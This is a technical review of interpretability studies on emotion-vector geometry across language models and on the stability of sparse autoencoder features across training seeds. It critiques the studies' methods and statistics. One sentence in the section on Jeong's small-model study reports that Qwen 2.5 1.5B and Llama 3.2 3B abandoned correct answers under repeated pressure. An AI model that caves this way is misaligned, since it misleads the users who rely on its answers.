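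The match in the first component's variance is probably partly coincidence, because it depends on the layer and the size of the model. In Gemma 2 27B, the component's share of the variance is 43% at layer 10 and about 42% at the last layer, although Hollowell had fixed the layer in advance. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, ran the same procedure on base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. In the base models, the share fell from 31.6% at 2 billion parameters to 29.8% at 9 billion and 26.7% at 27 billion.

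Across the same six models, the first component's correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78. The claim that the main axis tracks valence therefore survived changes that altered the size of the axis. Instruction tuning made little difference, raising the valence correlation by an average of 0.056 and lowering the arousal correlation by an average of 0.083. Both changes were well below 0.15, which Hollowell set in advance as the smallest change worth counting.

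### Why the arousal axis moves

Of the two correlations, the one for arousal is the closer match, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated. When Hollowell recomputed the principal components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal was no longer on the second component. With random sets of 27 emotions, it was not on the second component about two-thirds of the time, and its median correlation with that component was 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who studied 27 emotions in three other models, found no single component for arousal.

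Principal components are unstable when two of them have similar variances. Suppose a new list of emotions introduces a covariance ε between two components with variances λ and μ. The new axes are then turned by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ − μ)

In Gemma 2 27B, the first three components hold 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. An ε of 0.9 in the same units rotates the first and second axes by about 4°, but the second and third by 22.5°. So a small change that barely moves the valence axis can mix arousal with whatever lies on the third axis.

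The plane of the second and third components is more stable across layers than either axis. The second component's correlation with arousal, ignoring the sign, was only 0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31, while the best combination of the two components reached 0.71 and 0.75. A fit that could use several components reached 0.89, close to the 0.87 that Sun and colleagues obtained with a supervised method. Arousal can therefore be recovered from the vectors in both studies, but the claim that it has its own principal axis does not hold.

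In the six-model study, arousal's component also depended on which emotions were included. With only the 45 rated emotions, arousal fell on the third component in all six models. When Hollowell resampled those emotions 1,000 times, arousal returned to the second component in 25 to 36% of the draws, depending on the model. Moving by one layer can matter as much as changing the list of emotions. In the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, the two-thirds point is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. In the base version, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, a gap almost as large as the apparent improvement from the smallest base model to the largest.

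With the emotions fixed, a Procrustes fit never had to rotate the plane of one model's first two components by more than 2.2° to match another's. This rotation can't show whether arousal moved between the second and third components, because the third lies outside the plane. Such a move would show up only in the mismatch left after the fit. In eight of nine comparisons, that mismatch was larger than story sampling could explain.

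The choice of texts also matters. Van der Ben and colleagues, whose results Hollowell discusses, found a peak arousal correlation of 0.17 to 0.21 using one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 using another.

### Ten families with soft edges

K-means starts from random centres, so the same vectors can give different families on different runs. The seed here belongs to the clustering, not to the training of the network. To compare two groupings, researchers can take every pair of emotions and check whether the groupings agree on it, either by keeping the pair together or by separating it. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which they agree. Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

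adjusted index = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The adjusted Rand index falls quickly. Suppose one run splits six emotions into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another splits them into {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, so only C has moved. The two groupings agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 0.667. The agreement expected by chance is 0.507, so the adjusted index is (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.32.

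Across 50 clustering seeds, Gemma 2 27B's groupings had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.686 with one another (minimum 0.467) and 0.660 with Claude's published families. The two models' families therefore differ about as much as two runs on one model do, and a researcher who compared a single run of each could easily mistake clustering noise for a difference between the models. The six-model study found the same pattern, with indices of 0.53 to 0.81 between models and 0.66 to 0.72 between runs on one model.

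In some families, the central emotions are grouped much more consistently than the marginal ones. Joy, anger and fear formed recognisable families again in Gemma, while "infatuated", "restless" and "bored" changed family from run to run. Claims about nearest neighbours avoid this problem because they don't depend on clustering. "Afraid" is closest to "scared" (cosine 0.987), and "joyful" is closest to "happy" (0.977). The choice of ten families has no independent support, because Hollowell took it from the original study.

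### Six models with almost the same similarity table

In the six-model study, Hollowell computed the cosine between each pair of the 171 vectors in each model, then compared the models' tables of cosines, again using cosine. Nine comparisons gave values from 0.992 to 0.996. To estimate how much of the shortfall from 1 was noise, Hollowell resampled the stories within each model. At least 95% of the resampled pairs had a cosine of 0.9976 or higher, so the models differ by more than sampling noise, but only slightly.

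Hollowell also tested whether one model's vectors predict another's. The models' hidden states range from 2,304 to 4,608 entries, so the test requires a map between them. Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single rescaling on four fifths of the emotions, used them to map the remaining vectors into the other model, and ranked all 171 of that model's vectors by closeness to each prediction. A rank of 1 means the correct emotion's vector was the closest.

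The median rank was 1 for all fifteen pairs of models, and only one emotion missed rank 1 in any pair. For the fit from the smallest base model to the largest, the median cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.972. Near-synonyms can't explain this success, because every emotion still reached rank 1 when Hollowell left out a whole family at a time, so that the fit contained no emotions closely related to the held-out ones.

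The maps and the tables are not independent evidence, because if two sets of vectors have the same lengths and cosines, some rotation carries one set exactly onto the other. When the tables agree above 0.99, a rotation is therefore almost guaranteed to fit well.

The vectors for all six models also came from the same stories. Hollowell removed part of this advantage by computing one model's vectors from 50 of the topics and the other's from the remaining 50. The right emotion then came first for 87 to 92% of the held-out emotions. Within a single model, the same split by topic gave 88 to 92%. Changing the topics lowered accuracy noticeably, but changing the model as well lowered it very little further.

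### Shared computation or shared words

Hollowell also matched emotions across the two halves of the topics without a language model, using only counts of the words in the stories about each emotion. This found the right emotion 88% of the time, as often as the language models' vectors did.

A second baseline uses token embeddings, the fixed vectors a language model looks up for each token before any layer runs. Hollowell averaged these vectors over each story, ignoring word order, and then applied the usual subtraction and cleaning. The table compares the result with layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B.

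| | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Agreement with the similarity table at layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

The rotation test worked just as well on the embeddings. In all thirty ordered pairs of models, every held-out emotion ranked first. Passing the test therefore can't show that two models process emotion the same way, because the embeddings pass it before the models have done any processing.

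Even the embeddings may owe part of their structure to the stories. The average embedding for emotion e is Σ fₑ(t)xₜ, where xₜ is the vector for token t and fₑ(t) is the share of tokens in the stories about e that are t. If different tokens had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the dot product between the averages for emotions e and g would be proportional to

Σ fₑ(t)f_g(t)

which measures only how much the two sets of stories overlap in their words. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so even an untrained embedding table would produce much of this pattern. Repeating the analysis with random embeddings would separate word counts from what the model has learned about word meaning.

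Cleaning also affects the baseline. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the embeddings' first component correlated with valence at only 0.03 to 0.07 before cleaning and at about 0.5 after it. In the 27-billion-parameter models, the correlation was already 0.38 before cleaning. The claim that the embeddings contain a valence axis therefore applies to cleaned embeddings, at least in the smaller models.

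Some of the agreement does seem to come from shared computation. Two tables with a cosine of 0.99 are about 8° apart, while the table at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B is 28° from the table of its own embeddings. The layers therefore changed the arrangement of the emotions but left the tables close to each other across models. The embeddings of different models are arranged much alike, so the tables would have become less alike if each model's layers had rearranged the emotions in their own way. Arousal is part of what the layers add, since its correlation rose from 0.13–0.18 in the embeddings to 0.36–0.67 at the chosen layers.

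A cosine of 0.88 between tables indicates less agreement than it seems to. The first twelve layers of Gemma 2 27B agree with layer 31 at 0.89, but on average an emotion keeps only three or four of its five nearest neighbours. The shared computation also may not extend beyond Gemma 2, because the six models share a tokenizer and training data, and Google trained the two smaller sizes to imitate a larger model.

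Hollowell also looked for the geometry in ordinary text by correlating the scores of each pair of emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B over 831,703 tokens from the documents that activated the vectors most. These correlations agreed with the cosines between the vectors at 0.907. Much of that agreement follows from algebra, because the correlation between two vectors' scores is their covariance-adjusted cosine, in the form used for probe weights. This equals the ordinary cosine if the covariance stretches all the relevant directions equally. The result therefore shows that the covariance distorts the angles only moderately, and it is weaker evidence that the model uses this geometry when it processes text.

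### Twelve small models from six families

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) tested a wider range of models, with base and instruction-tuned versions from each of six families and sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave the models short passages about a person feeling one of 20 emotions, or nothing in particular, and recorded the hidden state at the final token, a method Jeong calls comprehension extraction. For each model, Jeong used the layer where the emotion vectors were least similar on average, and compared the models by RSA with rank correlations.

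The rank correlations between instruction-tuned models from five families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, they ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. These figures are not directly comparable with Hollowell's 0.99, which is a cosine similarity between tables.

Averaged word embeddings can't directly explain this agreement, because Jeong used only the final token. That token's embedding contains little about the rest of the passage, and Hollowell notes that Zhang and Zhong found emotion probes performed at chance on it. The layers must therefore have moved emotion information to the final token. But Jeong used the same passages for all twelve models, so anything peculiar to a passage about guilt affects every model's guilt vector in a similar way. The size of this effect depends on the number of passages, which is unclear.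 Jeong describes using several per emotion, but mentions 21 labelled passages in an appendix, which would be one per emotion.

Models with similar emotion tables can behave very differently. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up correct answers under repeated pressure in 80% of scenarios and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 20%, but their tables had a correlation of 0.81.

The sixth family was the exception, as the base version of Gemma-3 1B had correlations of only about 0.2 with every other model, including its instruction-tuned version. The base model's hidden states are extremely anisotropic, with an average cosine of 0.997 between unrelated neutral sentences, and Jeong concludes that its cosines are unreliable.

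Anisotropy is not a complete explanation, because Jeong had already subtracted the average over all emotions. An outlier coordinate could still dominate the cosines, and numerical error is another possible cause. Jeong used float16, and the model produced invalid values from about layer 12, not far above the layer 9 that Jeong analysed. Hollowell also got invalid values with float16 on Gemma 2 27B and used bfloat16, which can represent much larger numbers. Until someone repeats Jeong's measurement in such a format, the 0.2 is poor evidence that Gemma-3 1B arranges emotions differently.

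### When the model writes the text

Researchers can extract emotion vectors while a model writes about an emotion (generation extraction) or while it reads about one (comprehension extraction). Jeong compared the two methods in the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the correlations between similarity tables from the same model.

| Comparison | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
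|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and generation, both 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Two versions of generation | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Generation in 16-bit and in 8-bit precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Comprehension in 16-bit and generation in 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |

On their face, these numbers seriously undermine relational claims. Results from two different models given the same passages agree at 0.74 or more, while results from two versions of the same method on one model do not agree at all. Jeong concludes that methodological details that researchers rarely report can change the geometry completely.

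The two versions of generation differed in eight ways at once: the number of prompts, the number of texts per prompt, how the model chose its words, the maximum length, the token position, the layer, the chat formatting and the average that Jeong subtracted. Some of these differences should matter even with unlimited data. For instance, subtracting the average neutral state instead of the average over emotions can leave a component shared by all the vectors, which can change the order of their cosines.

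Noise from small samples may matter more. One version used a single text per emotion. The other nominally used fifty, ten from each of five prompts, but generated them with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Each prompt should therefore produce the same text all ten times, leaving about five distinct texts per emotion.

A rough calculation shows what so few texts could do. In the simple sampling model, a vector from n texts has a reliability of R = n/(n + k). The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues had a k of about 10 when they were not in matched pairs, which would give R = 0.33 for five texts and 0.09 for one. Noise shrinks each true cosine to R times its value and adds a random error, so a noisy table's correlation with the true table is about

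Rσ / √(R²σ² + (1 − R²)/D)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true cosines and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the noise varies. In Jeong's comprehension data, σ is about 0.1 for these two models. If D is 100, the two noisy tables have correlations of 0.33 and 0.09 with the true one, and of about 0.03 with each other. That is as low as anything Jeong measured, even though the calculation assumes that none of the other settings matters. If the noise spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, however, the tables should still agree at about 0.46. Few samples could therefore explain the lowest values, but only if the noise is concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

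The Mistral results contain another sign of noise. Agreement between comprehension and generation vectors was 0.091 when both came from the 16-bit model, and 0.409 when the generation vectors came from the 8-bit model. There is no obvious reason for coarser rounding to improve agreement, and tables based on five texts could easily differ this much by chance.

In the comparison between 16-bit and 8-bit precision, the change in rounding probably changed the generated text, as in Khatri's experiments, so 0.215 and 0.527 may reflect the stories as much as the rounding. Running both versions of the model on the same texts would isolate the effect of precision.

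Jeong does not report split-half agreement for any of these settings. Jeong's conclusion would hold if two sets of fresh texts with identical settings agreed at 0.9, but if they also agreed at only 0.03, the eight differences would need no explanation.

### Stories, faces and scenes

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sources with far more data. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three 8-billion-parameter vision–language models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3). The seven sources were three sets of generated stories, two collections of real faces, one set of generated portraits and one set of generated scenes. Six of them had at least 1,200 examples per emotion.

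They separate three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is axis alignment, or whether the leading components match human ratings of valence and arousal. The second is relational geometry, or whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. The third is vector correspondence, or whether the vectors for the same emotion point the same way, either directly or after a rotation.

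| | Different models, same source | Same model, different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Relational geometry, median RSA | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Relational geometry, median CKA | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Vector correspondence, direct cosine | near 0 (Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL) | 0.15–0.31 (text and images) |

Emotion vectors from two sources in one model look more alike than those from two models when compared by direct cosine, but relational geometry makes the models look almost identical and the sources clearly different. The near-zero cosine between models is uninformative because the two networks' axes are unrelated.

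The axis alignment result resembles Hollowell's. The first component matched valence fairly consistently across sources, but the second component's match with arousal varied, both among the stories and among the images.

CKA is a poor guide with only six emotions. Averaged over every way of matching the emotions of one set with those of the other, it equals

1 / [(n − 1)√(Σλᵢ² · Σμⱼ²)]

where n is the number of emotions and λᵢ and μⱼ are the shares of variance on the components of the two sets. Xing and colleagues report that the first component held 30 to 46% of the variance and the first two together 55 to 75%. With such shares, an arbitrary matching would score roughly 0.6 to 0.9, so a CKA of 0.90 between sources may be hardly better than chance. The RSA correlation of 0.66 is more informative, because its average over arbitrary matchings is 0, though it rests on only 15 distances.

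Much of the difference between sources came from RAF-DB, one of the face datasets. In all three models, RAF-DB placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, while the other sources more often placed disgust near anger and fear near surprise. RAF-DB was also the smallest source, with 281 to 500 images per class. All three models were given the same images, so their agreement doesn't rule out sampling error.

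Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation between text and image vectors on five emotions and tested it on the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the cosine for the held-out emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons clearly beat shuffled labels. For the fourth source, RAF-DB, only four of nine comparisons did. Centring over six emotions places the sixth vector in the space that the other five span, so it is not entirely new to the fit. The shuffled labels have the same advantage, so they are a fair control.

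Vectors with low cosines between them also had similar effects. Xing and colleagues found that text-derived vectors added at the image positions changed how a model interpreted a face about as strongly as image-derived vectors did. For Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, a rotation fitted only on ordinary photographs raised the average cosine between matching emotion vectors from near 0 to 0.47. A rotation fitted on neutral faces raised it to 0.70.

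### Which relational claims held

| Claim | New model, same texts | New list of emotions or new layer | New texts or extraction settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first component tracks valence | Held | Held, though more weakly in early layers | Mostly held |
| The second component tracks arousal | Held, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.67 | Failed | Varied |
| The vectors fall into ten particular families | Cores held, edges no firmer than between clustering runs | Not tested | Not tested |
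| The similarity table is the same | Held closely within Gemma 2 and well across five other families | Nearly the same in neighbouring layers | Weakened between sources, near 0 between two versions of generation |
| A rotation matches held-out emotions | Held, but also for token embeddings | Held with a whole family left out | Held across topics, less well between text and images |

The arousal axis and the edges of the families were not stable, even though both are relational. The arousal axis depends on a small gap between two variances, and an emotion at the edge of a family can be almost equally close to two centres. The valence axis and the closest neighbours have much wider margins.

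The similarity table is the most impressive result and the hardest to interpret, because the models in each comparison nearly always processed the same texts. Hollowell's split by topic is an exception, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both halves. Giving each model a different set of stories by independent human authors would show how much of the agreement comes from the models rather than the texts.

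## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds

Emotion vectors start from a list of emotions that a researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list of directions and may learn a different list if it is trained again. The simplest test retrains the SAE from a new seed and keeps the language model, the layer and the training texts fixed. Both runs then process identical hidden states, so any difference between the directions they learn comes from the SAE's random starting weights.

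### How sparsity can fix the directions

An SAE computes the feature activities z and the rebuilt hidden state ĥ in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Row i of W_enc determines how strongly feature i responds to h, and column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. In a ReLU SAE, σ is ReLU and training uses the sparsity penalty λ‖z‖₁. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activities and needs no penalty. Researchers usually fix every dᵢ at length 1, because otherwise a ReLU SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions, without changing the reconstruction.

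Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the feature directions, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same hidden states. A sparsity penalty can narrow the choice. Suppose every hidden state lies in one plane, has length 1 and points at 0°, 120° or 240°. If run A has features at those three angles, each state needs one active feature, for a penalty of 1. Run B, with features at 60°, 180° and 300°, can also rebuild every state. But it needs the sum of the features at 60° and 300° to rebuild the state at 0°, for a penalty of 2, so the penalty favours run A.

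If the states are spread evenly around the plane, both dictionaries have the same average sparsity penalty, about 1.65, so the seed determines which one a run learns. The two runs then represent the same plane with different axes. Each feature's closest counterpart in the other run is 60° away, a cosine of only 0.5.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem about when a dataset determines a unique sparse dictionary. The theorem applies to dictionaries in which no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct a suitable dataset exactly, they are identical except for the order and scaling of their features.

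The condition is equivalent to any 2k directions being linearly independent, so three features in one plane violate it when k is 2 or more. The theorem also assumes a dataset that, for 16,384 features and k = 64, has more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, and it assumes zero error, which real SAEs never reach. It shows that sparsity can determine a basis in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that two trained SAEs will agree.

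### Matching features between runs

Features have no fixed order, so researchers must pair them before comparing runs. The simplest rule pairs each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other that has the highest cosine similarity to it, so several features can be paired with the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine similarity. Researchers then usually count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

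A cosine threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. In a space with 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. But two features that meet the threshold can still be about 45° apart, so matched features need not be nearly identical.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns, and counted a feature as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained from different seeds on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k lowered the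 overlap, and longer training raised it.

They also compared nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one of them. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight SAEs, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would appear in none of them. So some features must be far more likely to reappear than others.

Many of the features that had no close match in the other SAE were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with an accuracy of 0.865 which texts activated the feature, but the feature's cosine similarity to its matched feature in the other SAE was 0.10.

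The percentage of features shared across seeds depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) trained three TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With k = 64, about 64% of features had a decoder match in both other runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied the same layer of the same model and found decoder matches for fewer than 10% of features. Its dictionary was twice as large, and the amount of training may also have differed. In Lim and colleagues' runs, excluding features that had a match in only one other run, the share with matches in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

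### 96 dictionaries for one layer

With enough runs, researchers can estimate each feature's own chance of returning. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. All 96 used the same texts in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

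reappearance rate = number of SAEs with a match / 95

The average rate was about 0.75 using the highest-cosine rule, and the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same matches. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the rule doesn't use the encoder.

The rates cluster near 0 and 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their comparisons on this layer, 45 to 52% of features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable. About 40% were in neither group.

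Typical stable features were active on phrases such as "so as to" or on reflexive pronouns, while typical unstable ones were active on fragments such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

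To measure what stable and unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and rebuilt the hidden states without them. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable features). Removing stable features still reduced the explained variance much more. When they put the rebuilt states back into GPT-2, removing stable features also worsened its next-word predictions much more.

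The test shows that unstable features contribute little on average over all tokens. Some of them could still be important in particular texts, because an average can hide a feature that matters a great deal on the few tokens where it is active.

More training didn't eliminate the unstable group. Its share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### ReLU and TopK

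Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less stable across seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Their comparison also included JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
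| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs reconstruct the hidden states less accurately than TopK SAEs at a given sparsity, but that doesn't fully explain why they are more stable across seeds. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features is more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, even though the two have nearly the same explained variance.

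Song and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on Pythia-160M, where TopK was among the most consistent of seven SAE types. They measured the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching and chose the settings for each type that maximized it. Their ReLU SAE had more features that were rarely active, and those features lowered its average.

When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cosine threshold, the percentages changed but the order of the SAE types stayed the same. The order did change with Song and colleagues' measure and training settings.

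### A subspace that returns

Unstable features could be noise, or they could be different axes for a subspace that every run finds, as in the plane example. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by finding the subspace that best captures the decoder directions of one SAE's unstable features. That subspace captured the unstable features of other SAEs almost as well as their own best subspaces did. A classifier trained on one SAE's decoder directions could also pick out the unstable features in another. For features that never reappeared in other seeds, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.73, whether tested on the same seed or a different one. Labelling every feature unstable would score below 0.2.

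The shared region has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of an average direction, so agreement between subspaces this large is weaker evidence than agreement between planes would be. The classifier is better evidence that the unstable features occupy a distinct region.

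Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial hidden states from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Twenty of these directions lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but recovered those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. Different choices of axes are therefore a plausible cause of instability in GPT-2, though this result doesn't prove that they cause all of it.

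Lim and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable, which seems to conflict with this explanation. They had expected these features to be less stable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose axes. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours predicted, with an AUROC of 0.816, whether the feature would reappear under another seed. Adding five other statistics from the same run raised the AUROC to 0.869.

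One possible reason is that a crowded region is likely to contain some direction close enough to a feature to pass the threshold, even if it isn't the true counterpart. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features were active. The median correlation in activity was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches seem genuine.

Both findings can hold because crowding measures how close a feature's nearest neighbours are, while the size of the subspace depends on the whole group. Directions spread over 450 dimensions can all be nearly perpendicular to one another and still span fewer dimensions than the stable features do.

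### Dictionaries that start out the same

Two runs can also agree because they never had a chance to differ. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed a design that greatly improved stability in image models. Its dictionary is

D = WC

where each row of C is the centre of a cluster of hidden states, found by k-means, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. Every feature is therefore a weighted average of cluster centres. A relaxed version lets features move a limited distance away from these averages.

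Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the improvement to initialisation. Every run used the same C and began with W equal to the identity matrix, so all the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start with different dictionaries converge during training.

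To separate the effect of the design from that of the starting point, they initialized an ordinary TopK SAE's dictionary with the same cluster centres. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched features, where 0 means identical dictionaries.

| SAE | DINOv2 (images) | Pythia-160M (text) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
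| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary SAEs with a shared start learned more similar features across runs than archetypal SAEs did, and they also reconstructed the hidden states more accurately. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, the features converged across runs, but more slowly than in ordinary SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for the ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one image class and one layer of one language model, with default settings, so the archetypal design could still help elsewhere.

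Anisotropy can make the agreement look even better, because it makes the cluster centres all point in similar directions. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity between centres was 0.362 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards.

A shared initialization can also affect comparisons that aren't about seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that it used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. They suspect that this explains why another study could match features so well between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. A shared initialization is still useful for making a dictionary that others can reproduce, but it can't show that the data determine the features.

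### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can have the same decoder direction and be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each one is removed. Li used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, subtracted a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ in the output. Li then did the same for the feature's match in another SAE, which gave a change δ′. The pair passes if

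‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

when both squared lengths are summed over 500 images. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

The same error, measured at the edited layer, has a simple formula:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activities across the image tokens, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those activities. The error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². For the error to be at most 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. A pair that only just meets the usual matching threshold, with c = 0.7, has an error of at least 0.51 even if both features are active on the same tokens. If ρ is 0.9, close to the median correlation that Lim and colleagues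 measured, c must be at least about 0.96.

The error at the edited layer mispredicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. A cosine of 0.7 therefore suggests that two features are related, but it is too low to treat them as interchangeable. Li's percentages are for image models, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for language models.

### Ways to raise stability

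Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear across seeds. This method requires several training runs. After brief tuning, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but the tuning made some of the chosen features less likely to reappear. Seed-dependent directions may therefore be useful for reconstruction.

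Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Among features that remained in use, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule across three seeds rose from below 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, the setting they examined most closely, the number of features in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is proportionally a much smaller increase than the rise in the share. They suspect that training a smaller SAE would give much of the same benefit.

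They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled features, which had no valid description. Counting those as failures would lower it to 8.0%.

A third method changes the relation between a feature's encoder row w and its decoder direction d. If a single feature rebuilds a state x = αd perfectly, then (w·αd)d = αd, so w·d = 1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, impose this on every feature by training a free vector a and setting

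w = a + [(1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²] d

In their tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint left almost no unused features and usually improved reconstruction. On Gemma, it also made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. Unlike a shared start, the constraint lets runs start from different dictionaries.

### The model's own units or one useful decomposition

Many researchers hope that SAEs can recover the units in which a model computes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features are atomic, meaning they can't be divided further. Seed dependence counts against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

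"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether an SAE finds all the features by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. The paper also tested whether features can be broken into smaller ones, by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

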